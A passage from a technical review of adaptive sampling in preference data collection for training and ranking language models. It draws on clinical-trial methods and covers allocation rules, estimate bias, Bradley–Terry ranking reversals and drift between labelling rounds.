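| Separate coin flip for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
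| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Always the better treatment (impossible in practice) | 200 | 0% | 70 |

Tempered Thompson sampling raises each treatment's probability of being best to a power c and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In this version, c grows from 0, which gives an equal split, to 1/2. At c = 1/2, a treatment with a 90% chance of being better gets 75% of the patients. The doubly adaptive biased coin steers the trial towards a chosen target split, using the success rates estimated so far.

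The table supports both sides. Thompson sampling gains five successes in 200 patients, half of what a perfect rule would gain, but doubles the risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment. The gentler rules nearly eliminate that risk but also lose most of the benefit. The risk also depends on the size of the trial. With 654 patients, an equal split has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the treatments. In a trial of that size, Thompson sampling averages 220 successes, against 196 for an equal split, and the risk that the worse treatment gets more patients than the better one, by over a tenth of the trial, falls to 4.2%. Even then, the worse treatment sometimes ends up with hundreds more patients.

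Whether the gain is worth a loss of power depends on how many future patients need the answer. Almost all patients with a common heart disease are outside the trial, so a clear result matters most. A trial for a rare childhood cancer may include a large share of all patients. The investigators could enlarge the trial to restore its power, but more people would then take part before anyone knows the answer.

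Preference collection mostly lacks this ethical benefit, except when a live product collects preferences from its own users, who may rely on the answers they see. Skewing the allocation still reduces statistical power, so a developer usually needs another reason to do it.

### Why the number of arms matters

Suppose a developer compares two models whose win rates have similar variance. If one gets a share s of the n labels, the estimate of the difference is only as precise as it would be with

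$$4s(1-s)\,n$$

labels split equally. With 1,000 labels and a 90–10 split, that is 360. The 900 labels on the favourite cannot make up for the 100 on its rival, because the uncertainty about the rival dominates the difference.

An equal split is not always the most powerful, however. When outcomes are successes or failures, the best share for arm 1 is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}},$$

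where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two success rates. This is called Neyman allocation. It favours the arm with the more variable outcomes, which need not be the better one. With success rates of 90% and 70%, it gives the worse treatment 60% of the patients. Another target minimises the expected number of failures for a given power, and gives arm 1 a share of $\sqrt{p_1}/(\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1})$. With rates of 35% and 25%, that puts 54% of patients on the better treatment. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which a biased coin aimed at this target matched or slightly exceeded the power of equal randomisation, with fewer failures every time.

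With two arms, response-adaptive randomisation need not reduce power, but it offers almost no gain in preference collection. For models that win 60% and 50% of their comparisons against a baseline, Neyman allocation assigns 49.5% of the labels to the first model. Rules that heavily skew the allocation reduce power, bias the averages and make a trial more vulnerable to time trends.

When a study has several arms, a developer can move labels from a clear loser to the comparisons that matter. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels to compare four new models with the current one, all rated against a common baseline. An equal split gives each of the five models 200 labels, and the difference between the best new model and the current one has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the developer instead gives each model 80 labels first, then splits the other 600 between the current model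 and the leading new one, those two end with 380 each. The standard error falls to about 3.6 points, before any correction for choosing the leader.

The gain depends on continuing to sample the current model. A rule that favours only the best arm would collect too few samples from the current model, and the comparison would lose precision, just as it does with two arms. This may help explain why trial simulations disagree. Wathen and Thall found that, in five-arm trials, several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal randomisation to select a superior treatment. But Robertson and colleagues cite other simulations in which adaptive rules beat designs that drop weak treatments in stages, provided only one treatment worked. Simulations of three-arm trials with an optimised target split found gains in power of two to four percentage points. Power in those simulations meant the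 chance of detecting any difference between the treatments, which is easier than showing which one is best.

### A rule for choosing the best option

In *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann designed a rule for assigning participants in experiments that run in waves and end with the choice of one option. Like Che and Namkoong, they judge an experiment only by how good the chosen option is. Thompson sampling is poorly suited to this goal because once one option has a 99% chance of being best, it receives 99% of the next wave, and the experimenter learns very little about whether another option is better.

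Their rule, exploration sampling, starts from the same probabilities. If $p_k$ is the current probability that option k is the best, its share of the next wave is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% of being the best. Thompson sampling would divide the next 1,000 labels 900, 80 and 20. Exploration sampling would divide them about 491, 402 and 107, so most of the labels taken from the leading model go to the second most likely model.

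The leader's share of the wave never rises above one half. As its probability approaches 1, its term in the formula approaches the sum of all the other terms, so it gets about half the wave and the other options share the rest according to how plausible each remains. With only two options, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the rule always splits the wave equally. Adaptation therefore helps only when there are more than two options, by deciding which of them to keep comparing.

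Exploration sampling is therefore well suited to comparing finished candidate models. It is easier to compute than Che and Namkoong's residual horizon method, but it does not account for how many rounds remain. It is poorly suited to choosing response pairs for training, because the developer does not need to find the single best response.

### Conflicting results on preference data

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether actively selecting pairs beats random sampling. Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage. Zhao and Jun report steady gains, and *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports very large gains from a method modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet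 opponents with similar scores.

| Study | Source of the responses | Labeller | Outcome | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models from 12 families | AI judge | Benchmark scores of the policy and of a reward model | Large-gap rules much better; older rules worse for the policy |
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | Several AI judges | Policy's win rate and general ability | No consistent gain |
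| Zhao and Jun | Existing pairs from an Anthropic dataset | People, in advance | Reward model accuracy; quality of the best of eight responses | Better |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | 100 abstract items | Simulated | Correlation of estimated with true scores | Same accuracy with under a seventh of the comparisons |

**Candidate pools.** Differences between the candidate pools probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies that trained policies. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models of very different quality. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. Training on random pairs raised the average from 0.506 by 0.046, compared with 0.127 for pairs chosen by double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.120 for those chosen by DeltaUCB. Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps in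 quality, after selecting the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable. But all their answers came from one model of at most seven billion parameters, so the largest gap available was probably modest.

In the larger pool, most of the benefit came from the contrast itself and little from learning between rounds. Always pairing a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 32 billion, and assuming that the larger one wins, raised the average by 0.137 without any labels. But the reward model's benchmark score rose by only 0.100 with this shortcut, compared with 0.278 with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models.

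A single model can still supply useful contrasts if some of its answers are right and others wrong. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using its own answers. After four rounds, the model solved 34.6% of the problems with random selection and 39.4% with a rule that combined unpredictability and large predicted gaps, much like the rule Oh and colleagues tested. On harder competition problems, random selection did slightly better after the first round. The variety of answers in the pool therefore seems to matter more than the number of models that wrote them.

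**Labellers.** Oh and colleagues used AI judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and active selection had no consistent advantage with any of them, so judge quality does not explain the null result. Human labelling remains largely untested. Zhao and Jun used real human choices, but people had made them before the algorithm selected any pairs. A live rater who sees one near tie after another may become slower or less consistent, and none of the four studies could detect that.

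**Baselines.** Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos compared their method with a weak baseline. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat what their best tournament rule achieved with fewer than 2,500. Better pairing alone cannot plausibly explain this gap. With the win probabilities they describe, and ignoring ties, the information from a comparison, p(1 − p), averages about 0.17 for random pairs and can never exceed 0.25. Perfectly matched pairs would therefore save about a third of the comparisons, but the reported saving is six-sevenths. Part of the gap may arise because they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the random pairs with only 20 small steps, too few to reach the best fit when comparisons are scarce. Their result is therefore weak evidence about language models, where responses also share features, so a label on one pair informs the scores of many others.

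How well the random-pair baseline performs also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs did much better with two alternatives to direct preference optimisation, but only with large datasets. The large-gap rules still reached their best performance with far fewer labels.

**Outcome measures.** A rule for choosing pairs can work well for training a reward model but poorly for training a policy. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax raised the reward model's score by 0.297, about the same as random pairs (0.278). The policy gained 0.016 with InfoMax, clearly less than the 0.046 it gained with random pairs. Double Thompson sampling, which tends to pair two strong answers, did worse than random pairs for both.

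A likely reason is that direct preference optimisation learns from which answer the rater preferred in each pair. If two answers are nearly equal, raters will choose each about half the time, and the resulting updates largely cancel. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result: a prompt can produce only small updates if the model predicts nearly even preferences for all pairs of its answers. "Are you an AI assistant?" is such a prompt, while a request for help with hacking can draw anything from a refusal to full instructions. Training on the 10% of prompts with the most varied predicted preferences gave better results than training on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues selected those prompts from data that were already labelled, so the result shows which data are useful but does not test a rule for choosing prompts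 during collection.

The one-sixth figure also applies only to policies. With the large-gap rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labels beat those trained on 60,000 labels for random pairs, but a reward model needed about 40,000 labels to match one trained on the full dataset. Much of the policies' gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.259 there, but only 0.055 on school mathematics.

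Zhao and Jun tested reward models but did not use them to train a policy. They trained a linear scoring layer on the features of a frozen language model and chose pairs in batches of 50. Their rule had the highest accuracy throughout. D-optimality started well but levelled off, while the near-tie rule started slowly and nearly caught up. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, the results again favoured their rule, though some confidence intervals included zero. In a separate simulation, the near-tie rule did far worse than random selection because the hard pairs all differed in the same way and the rule neglected everything else.

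A policy can also have a high win rate after losing accuracy. In some of the runs by Oh and colleagues, the policy beat its starting version more than 90% of the time according to the weakest judge, while its accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points. On a harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with random pairs and almost none with active selection. The average loss came from a few runs that collapsed, and the difference between random and active selection was much smaller for the stronger models.

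These results favour large-gap rules for training a policy when the pool contains both good and bad answers. For a reward model, they favour rules that combine uncertainty with variety. If all the responses come from one capable model and there is no clearly right answer, random pairs are a sensible default.

Active selection is also worthwhile only if the labeling it saves outweighs the extra time and computation it needs. Each cycle took Oh and colleagues about 20 times as long as with random sampling. Melikidze and colleagues' method needs 30 responses to every prompt, so 10,000 labels require 300,000 responses, whereas 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. Generating the extra responses is worth it if each label takes a doctor ten minutes, but probably not if an AI judge supplies it for a fraction of a cent.

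## How adaptive sampling biases estimates

An allocation rule can bias estimates as well as change their precision. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the whole collection, including every adaptive decision, differs from the true value. With adaptive collection, averages for abandoned arms tend to be too low, and the estimate for the leading arm tends to be too high. If the model is wrong, unequal sampling can also change the ranking it produces, even with unlimited data.

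### Why abandoned arms look too weak

Suppose a candidate model truly wins half of its comparisons with a baseline. The developer compares it twice, drops it if it wins neither, and otherwise compares it twice more.

| Wins in the first two | Probability | Total comparisons | Average recorded win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 75% |

The expected recorded win rate is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 75%, or 43.75%. A lucky start leads to more comparisons, which pull the average back towards 50%, but an unlucky start ends the collection and leaves the average at zero.

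The individual labels are unbiased. If the developer applied this rule to 1,000 such models, raters would make about 3,500 comparisons and the candidates would win about 1,750, or half. The bias appears when the developer computes a separate win rate for each model, because a dropped model's two comparisons count as much as a surviving model's four.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of this result. Every arm's average is too low, or at best unbiased, if the total number of observations is fixed and the allocation rule meets two conditions:

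- Exploit: if the rule would sample an arm given its current average, it would also sample that arm if the average were higher and everything else were the same.
- Independence of irrelevant options: when the rule does not sample an arm, that arm's past results have no influence on which other arm it samples.

With only two arms, the first condition is enough. Thompson sampling meets both conditions in common settings, as does the greedy rule, which always samples the arm with the highest average.

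The best arm can have the largest bias. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a greedy rule samples two arms once each and then gives a third observation to the leader, or to arm 1 if they tie. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true win rates, the biases are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the expected recorded rates are 54% and 45%, which understate the better arm by six percentage points and the weaker arm by five.

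Later work showed that the direction depends on the rule. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners, because its theorem covers only an arm and a stopping time fixed in advance. Choosing which arm to report because it did well pushes the estimate up, and so does stopping the whole experiment when an arm does well. For any arm named in advance, they derive the formula

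$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{recorded average},\ \text{number of observations})}{\text{expected number of observations}}.$$

The bias is negative if arms with high averages receive more observations, and positive if they receive fewer. In the opening example, the covariance is 0.21875 and the expected number of comparisons is 3.5, which gives the bias of −6.25 points.

Many rules for collecting preferences do not favour arms that win. Suppose a developer who wants to study close contests compares two models twice, and continues for two more comparisons only if each wins once. If the first model truly wins 70% of the time, its expected recorded win rate is

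$$0.49 \times 1 + 0.42 \times 0.6 + 0.09 \times 0 = 74.2\%.$$

A near-tie rule exaggerates the stronger model's advantage because it ends the comparison after a one-sided start. A developer who uses this rule therefore cannot assume that recorded win rates are too low.

The bias is often modest when the rule keeps exploring. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, which samples the arm with the highest value of its average plus a bonus for having few observations. The bonus is $f/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the arm's number of observations, T is the total for all arms, and $f = \sqrt{2\log T}$ at the end. When m arms tie for best, the bias of each is approximately

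$$-\,2\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{f\sqrt{n}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one outcome. If two models both win half the time and share 10,000 labels, the formula gives a bias of about −0.08 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 0.7 points. The bias shrinks only slightly faster than the standard error, however, and it would take 10¹⁶ labels to halve their ratio.

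Under UCB1, the estimate for a single best arm has almost no bias, because that arm receives most of the labels regardless of early results. For a clearly weaker arm, having few labels causes more error than the bias does. If the two models win 60% and 50% of the time, the weaker one gets about 880 of the 10,000 labels, and its estimate has a bias of roughly −0.4 points and a standard error of 1.7 points. More exploration reduces the bias, but halving the ratio of bias to standard error quadruples the regret.

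Greedy rules can produce much larger biases. In a two-arm simulation by Nie and colleagues, the bias was still 0.2 standard deviations of a single outcome after 1,000 observations. A greedy rule can permanently abandon an arm after a few bad results, and then collects no more data to correct that arm's estimate.

Like the earlier bandit results, these results assume that each arm's true win rate stays constant, so they apply better to finished models than to a policy still in training. By analogy, a reward model may underrate a type of response if early raters happened to dislike it and the policy then stopped producing it, though labels on similar responses could still correct the score.

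### Why leaders look too strong

Now suppose the developer compares two candidates with the baseline, twice each, and both truly win half the time. The developer picks the one with more wins, choosing at random if they tie. The leader has two wins with probability 7/16, one win with probability 8/16 and none with probability 1/16. Its expected first-round win rate is therefore

$$\frac{7}{16}\times 1+\frac{8}{16}\times\frac12 = 68.75\%.$$

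The bias comes from using the same results to choose the leader and to report how good it is. Before the choice, neither candidate's average is biased, because the allocation in this round was equal and fixed.

Larger samples reduce the bias but don't remove it. If four equally good models each get 200 labels, the leader's first-round win rate is too high by about 3.6 percentage points on average. With ten such models, it is too high by about 5.4 points. The bias is smaller when one model is much better than the rest, because luck then seldom decides which model leads.

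Collecting more labels for the leader reduces the error in its estimated win rate. If the leader of the four models receives 600 more labels, those labels alone give an unbiased estimate, while the estimate from all 800 is about 0.9 points too high. A first round of only 50 labels per model would inflate the leader's first-round win rate more, by about 7.3 points, but a pooled estimate from 800 labels would be only about 0.5 points too high. However, the smaller first round would be more likely to pick the wrong model.

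Drug developers face the same problem when they choose a dose partway through a trial. The draft E20 guideline published by FDA warns that selecting the treatment with the largest estimated effect at an interim analysis leads, on average, to overestimating that treatment's effect, and that developers who select a dose at a very early interim analysis may pick an inferior one. For the main result of a confirmatory trial, the guideline calls for an estimate with little or no bias, even if it is less precise.

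The overestimate also occurs when investigators select on a different outcome that predicts the main one. Suppose a developer uses an AI judge to choose among the four models, then reports how human raters judged the same responses. If a model happened to write unusually good responses in that sample, both its AI-judged and human win rates would be too high. If the two win rates have similar standard errors and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen model's human win rate is too high by about 1.8 points, half as much as if the developer had selected on the human labels. The developer would avoid this bias by collecting new human labels on newly sampled prompts.

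### How one dataset can contain both biases

The two biases can occur together. In the example with two candidates, suppose the developer runs two more comparisons for the leader and none for the other candidate. The leader's pooled win rate averages 59.4%, and the other candidate's stays at 31.25%. Each candidate is equally likely to lead, so a candidate chosen before collection starts has an expected measured win rate of 45.3%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, each candidate's measured win rate is therefore too low, even though the win rate reported for the leader is too high on average.

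*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022), a review of methods for clinical trials, defines unconditional bias as an estimate's average error over all possible trials. Conditional bias is the average error over only the trials with a particular result, such as those that select a given treatment. A developer who announces a winning model should worry about conditional bias, since readers see the estimate only because that model won.

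Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that the same pattern holds for sequential halving, a method that drops the worse half of the arms after each round. Each arm's average is biased low overall, but it is biased high when that arm wins and low when it loses. The reported gap between winners and losers is therefore exaggerated. In the two-candidate example, two equally good models appear to differ by 28 points.

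Removing bias can make an estimate less precise, and a slightly biased estimate is often closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one. A developer may therefore leave a small bias in a win rate used only to plan the next round, but should correct it or run a confirmatory round before publishing a comparison.

### How unequal sampling changes a wrong model's ranking

Comparisons used to rank several models can also produce results that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 50% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two results would require A to beat C about 93% of the time.

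Fitting the model produces the best compromise. Let $q_{AB}$ be the fitted chance that A beats B, and similarly for the other pairs. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each item equals the number that raters recorded. These conditions are called the score equations. If raters compare A and B m times as often as either other pair, the equations for A and B, with unlimited data, are

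$$m(0.6-q_{AB})+(0.5-q_{AC})=0,$$
$$-m(0.6-q_{AB})+(0.9-q_{BC})=0.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$2m(0.6-q_{AB}) = 0.4 + q_{AC}-q_{BC}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, then $q_{AB}$ is 0.5 and $q_{AC}$ equals $q_{BC}$, so the equation becomes 0.2m = 0.4, and m is 2. If B scores higher than A, then $q_{AB}$ is below 0.5 and $q_{AC}$ is below $q_{BC}$. The left side is then more than 0.2m and the right side is less than 0.4, so m must be less than 2. By the same reasoning, A can score higher than B only if m is more than 2.

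| A–B comparisons relative to each other pair | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 60% | 90% | 50% | |
| Equal | 43% | 73% | 67% | B |
| Twice as many | 50% | 70% | 70% | A and B tie |
| Four times as many | 55% | 68% | 72% | A |

With equal sampling, B ranks first because it wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 55%. As A–B comparisons become more common, they get more weight in the fit, and A moves ahead. Collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of whichever ranking the allocation produces.

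A near-tie rule could cause this reversal by itself. A and B have the closest scores under equal sampling, so the rule would compare them most often. They would remain the closest pair even after A took the lead.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in public rankings of language models. Organisers may collect more comparisons for close contests, new models or models that users like. Different sampling rules can then produce different rankings from the same human preferences, however large the sample. Sargent and colleagues therefore define the correct scores as those that fit best when every pair of models counts equally, and weight the labels to recover them.

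Preferences often depart from the Bradley–Terry model, although usually less than in this example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the choices of language models. In every combination of model and dataset, preference cycles and similar inconsistencies were too frequent for noise to explain. A developer who uses AI judges should therefore expect some mismatch between their choices and the Bradley–Terry model.

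Disagreement among people can have the same effect. If three raters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Adding rater types to the model may not help because, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group. Raters would have to rank at least three responses at a time.

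Equal sampling keeps the allocation rule from affecting the ranking, but the ranking may still not be the one the developer wants. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example in which one system scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The second has the higher average score (0.85 against 0.70), but the Bradley–Terry model ranks the first higher because it wins 70% of their comparisons.

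### What a correct likelihood fixes

A statistician might object that fitting a correct model by maximum likelihood already takes care of adaptive sampling. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over comparisons:

$$\prod_t \Pr(\text{pair}_t \mid \text{past data}) \times \Pr(\text{result}_t \mid \text{pair}_t,\ \text{scores}).$$

The allocation rule determines the first factor using only past data, so that factor does not depend on the unknown scores. Maximising the product therefore gives the same scores with or without it. This argument would fail if the developer chose pairs using information missing from the model, such as private notes on which raters were careless.

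The objection is right about the long run. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. For separate win rates, *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) requires only that every arm's number of observations grow without limit, so an arm's share of the labels can shrink as long as the rule never stops sampling it. Estimating scores also requires comparisons that link all the items, directly or through other items, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that the scores can be unstable when those links are sparse.

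A correct likelihood does not remove the bias when the number of labels is limited. In the opening example, the recorded win rate is the maximum-likelihood estimate from a correct model, but its expected value is still 43.75%. The likelihood also does not account for the developer's decision to report only the leader.

Collecting more labels may not reduce the bias relative to the standard error. Cho and colleagues analyse a two-round design that splits the first half of the labels equally between two arms and gives the second half to whichever arm is ahead, the leader. Suppose both arms win half the time and there are 10,000 labels. Their formula for large samples implies that the leader's pooled win rate is about 0.19 points too high on average, and the other arm's about 0.56 points too low. If we calculate the standard errors as if the sample sizes had been fixed, they are about 0.58 and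 1.0 points. With a million labels, the biases and standard errors are ten times smaller, so the bias is still about a third of the leader's standard error and over half of the other arm's. The errors also do not follow a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong even in very large samples.

When the model is wrong, the likelihood argument no longer rules out bias in the ranking from adaptive sampling. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that maximum likelihood then converges to the closest available model in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For pairwise comparisons, that divergence is an average over the pairs that raters saw, so changing how often each pair is shown can change which model is closest. The developer has to decide how much each pair should count and record every sampling probability, so that the analysis can reweight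 the comparisons to match.

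## Changes in raters, prompts and models between rounds

Most of the results so far assume that each arm's true win rate stays the same throughout collection. But raters come and go, developers revise the raters' instructions, users start asking for different things, and a supplier may update the opponent model. These changes can move every arm's win rate at once. This drift can make equally good arms look different unless the developer always divides the labels between them in the same ratio, in which case it doesn't distort the comparison.

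### How drift creates a false difference

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each beats a fixed reference model in 40% of comparisons in round one and 60% in round two, perhaps because the new prompts include more coding questions, which the reference answers badly. The developer collects 100 comparisons for each model in round one, then 160 for A and 40 for B in round two.

| | Wins in round one | Wins in round two | Pooled win rate |
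|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 96 of 160 | 136 of 260, or 52.3% |
| B | 40 of 100 | 24 of 40 | 64 of 140, or 45.7% |

A appears to be 6.6 points better, although the two models had identical win rates in each round. The gap arises because 62% of A's labels come from the easier second round, compared with 29% of B's. For two rounds, the false difference is

$$\text{drift} \times (\text{A's share of labels from round two} - \text{B's share of labels from round two}),$$

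which here is 20 × (0.615 − 0.286), or 6.6 points.

If the developer had split the labels 160 to 40 in both rounds, half of each model's labels would have come from round two, and both pooled win rates would have been 50%. The split can be uneven and rounds can differ in size as long as the ratio of A's labels to B's stays the same from round to round, but a response-adaptive rule changes that ratio by design.

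Drift can also bias the comparison against the favoured arm. If both arms' true win rates had fallen from 60% to 40%, A's pooled win rate would have been 47.7% and B's 54.3%.

Collecting more labels makes the problem worse, because the margin of error shrinks while the false difference stays the same. With 400 labels, an ordinary test at the 5% level would show a significant difference between A and B about 24% of the time. With 40,000 labels in the same proportions, a drift of only four points would produce a false gap of 1.3 points, and the test would show a significant difference about 70% of the time.

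### Simulated trials with time trends

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, measured how much drift raises the Type I error rate under different allocation rules. Each trial in their main simulations had 100 patients, who entered in blocks of 10 or 20. The treatments were equally good, and their success rate started at 30% and rose steadily by up to 24 percentage points. They simulated 5,000 trials for each setting and counted how often a test designed for a 5% error rate found a difference.

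Fixed equal randomisation kept the error rate at 5% however strong the trend. Robertson and colleagues quote the results of three adaptive rules for two treatments and blocks of ten:

| Rule | Type I error with no trend | Type I error with a 24-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coin that minimises failures for a given power | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| Thompson sampling | About 9% | Almost 15% |
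| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5% | Almost 25% |

The forward-looking Gittins index is designed to maximise successes over the whole trial, taking into account what future patients' results could reveal. It can shift allocation sharply and may stop using one treatment altogether. The biased coin is designed to split patients equally when the success rates are equal. Each treatment then gets a similar share of early and late patients, so drift has little effect on the comparison.

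Villar and colleagues conclude that a trend is a serious concern only if it changes the success rate by more than about a quarter, such as from 30% to 38%. This threshold is reassuring for a trial of 100 patients, but much smaller trends can mislead a developer with tens of thousands of labels.

The FDA's draft E20 guideline describes drift as perhaps the most concerning problem with response-adaptive randomisation. In its example, patients who enrol early are more likely to receive the control treatment and more likely to do badly, so the new treatment looks effective when it is not. According to the guideline, investigators should consider how long the trial will last and how likely patient characteristics or background care are to change. A week-long preference collection has less time to drift than a three-year trial, but a developer can change the instructions or replace the raters overnight.

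### Analyses that allow for drift

The simplest remedy is to stratify by round, which means comparing A with B within each round and then averaging the differences. In the example, the difference is zero in both rounds, so the false gap disappears. Stratifying reduces precision modestly. The 400 labels give the same precision as 328 labels split equally, compared with 364 for the pooled analysis that ignores drift.

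The developer can stratify a Bradley–Terry model by round, giving the reference model a separate score in each round while A and B each keep one score across rounds. The reference then scores about 0.4 above both models in round one and 0.4 below them in round two, and A and B receive equal scores. Drift within a round does not bias the comparison, because the sampling probabilities stay fixed until the round ends. However, a round in which B receives no labels provides no information about the difference between A and B.

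Allocation should therefore change only a few times. A developer who changes it after every 64 labels would need a separate stratum for each batch, and many batches would contain few labels for the weaker arm. E20 suggests changing the allocation at one or a few interim analyses and combining the stages with weights fixed in advance.

A re-randomisation test works even if the allocation changes often:

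1. The developer keeps the recorded outcomes in their original order.
2. A computer runs the allocation rule again from the start, randomly assigning those outcomes to A and B and updating the probabilities as the rule requires.
3. The computer repeats this many times and records the gap between A and B each time.
4. The developer checks whether the original gap is unusually large compared with the simulated ones.

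If the two models are interchangeable, each outcome would have been the same whichever model had been assigned to it. The simulated gaps therefore contain the same drift as the real one, so the developer does not need to know what form the drift took. In simulations by Villar and colleagues, the test kept the forward-looking Gittins rule's error rate below 5% at every level of drift they tried.

The re-randomisation test has less power. With 150 patients, success rates of 30% and 70%, and no drift, it detected the difference 61% of the time, compared with 81% for a standard test adjusted for the allocation rule. With fixed equal randomisation, the difference was detected 99% of the time. The re-randomisation test also requires a random allocation rule that a computer can rerun, so it cannot be used if the developer always sends the highest-scoring pair to a rater or adjusts the allocation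 by judgement between rounds.

Another option is to model the cause of the drift. In one set of simulations with three treatments, the share of patients with a good prognosis rose from 50% to 95%. Including prognosis in the analysis reduced the Gittins rule's Type I error rate from about 17% to about 6%. A developer collecting preferences could similarly include prompt category, language, rater and instruction version, but this corrects only for causes the developer has recorded.

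Adjustment also did not restore the power lost to lopsided allocation. When one treatment was better, the adjusted analysis detected it 37% of the time under the Gittins rule and 70% under equal randomisation. A version of the Gittins rule that always kept at least a third of patients on the control detected it 77% of the time, and trends barely affected its error rate.

All these analyses work best when drift affects every arm equally. If raters come to prefer short answers and model A writes more briefly than model B, the true difference between the models changes. Stratifying would then average the differences from before and after the change, and the developer would have to decide whether the older preferences still matter.

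### Comparing a new checkpoint with old results

When a new treatment is added to a platform trial, some of the control patients will have enrolled before it was available. Statisticians call them non-concurrent controls. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) explains that using these patients can increase power and reduce the number of new patients needed, but can bias the result if conditions have changed.

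The safest choice is to leave out control patients who could not have been randomised to the drug being tested. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* (Freitag, Zocholl and colleagues, 2025) does this, and also adjusts for time period, starting a new period whenever a treatment joins or leaves. Depression trials have an unusual reason for caution, because patients respond differently to a placebo depending on how likely they think they are to receive one, and that likelihood changes with the number of active treatments. The design therefore keeps at least 35% of patients on the control.

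A developer makes the same mistake by comparing the win rate of a new checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with the win rate recorded for an older one. Suppose the old checkpoint beat a baseline 55% of the time in March and the new one beats it 60% of the time in June. If the old checkpoint would also have won 60% of the time with June's raters and prompts, the new one is no better.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) fitted an AI evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas in one wave, then collected human ratings of newly selected AI ideas in a second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which looked like an improvement. But the score of an unchanged human-written idea, which people rated in both waves, rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting that rise left no improvement. This correction assumes that the raters' standards shifted equally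 for AI and human-written ideas, and a single repeated idea is not enough to establish that.

The developer can avoid this problem by including the old checkpoint in the new round. With 1,000 new labels split equally between the checkpoints, the difference in their win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Using all 1,000 for the new checkpoint and comparing it with 10,000 old labels appears to cut the standard error to 1.7 points. But if the drift is larger than about 2.7 points, this comparison has a larger error on average. Having raters compare the two checkpoints directly is often better still, because the same rater judges both answers to the same prompt.

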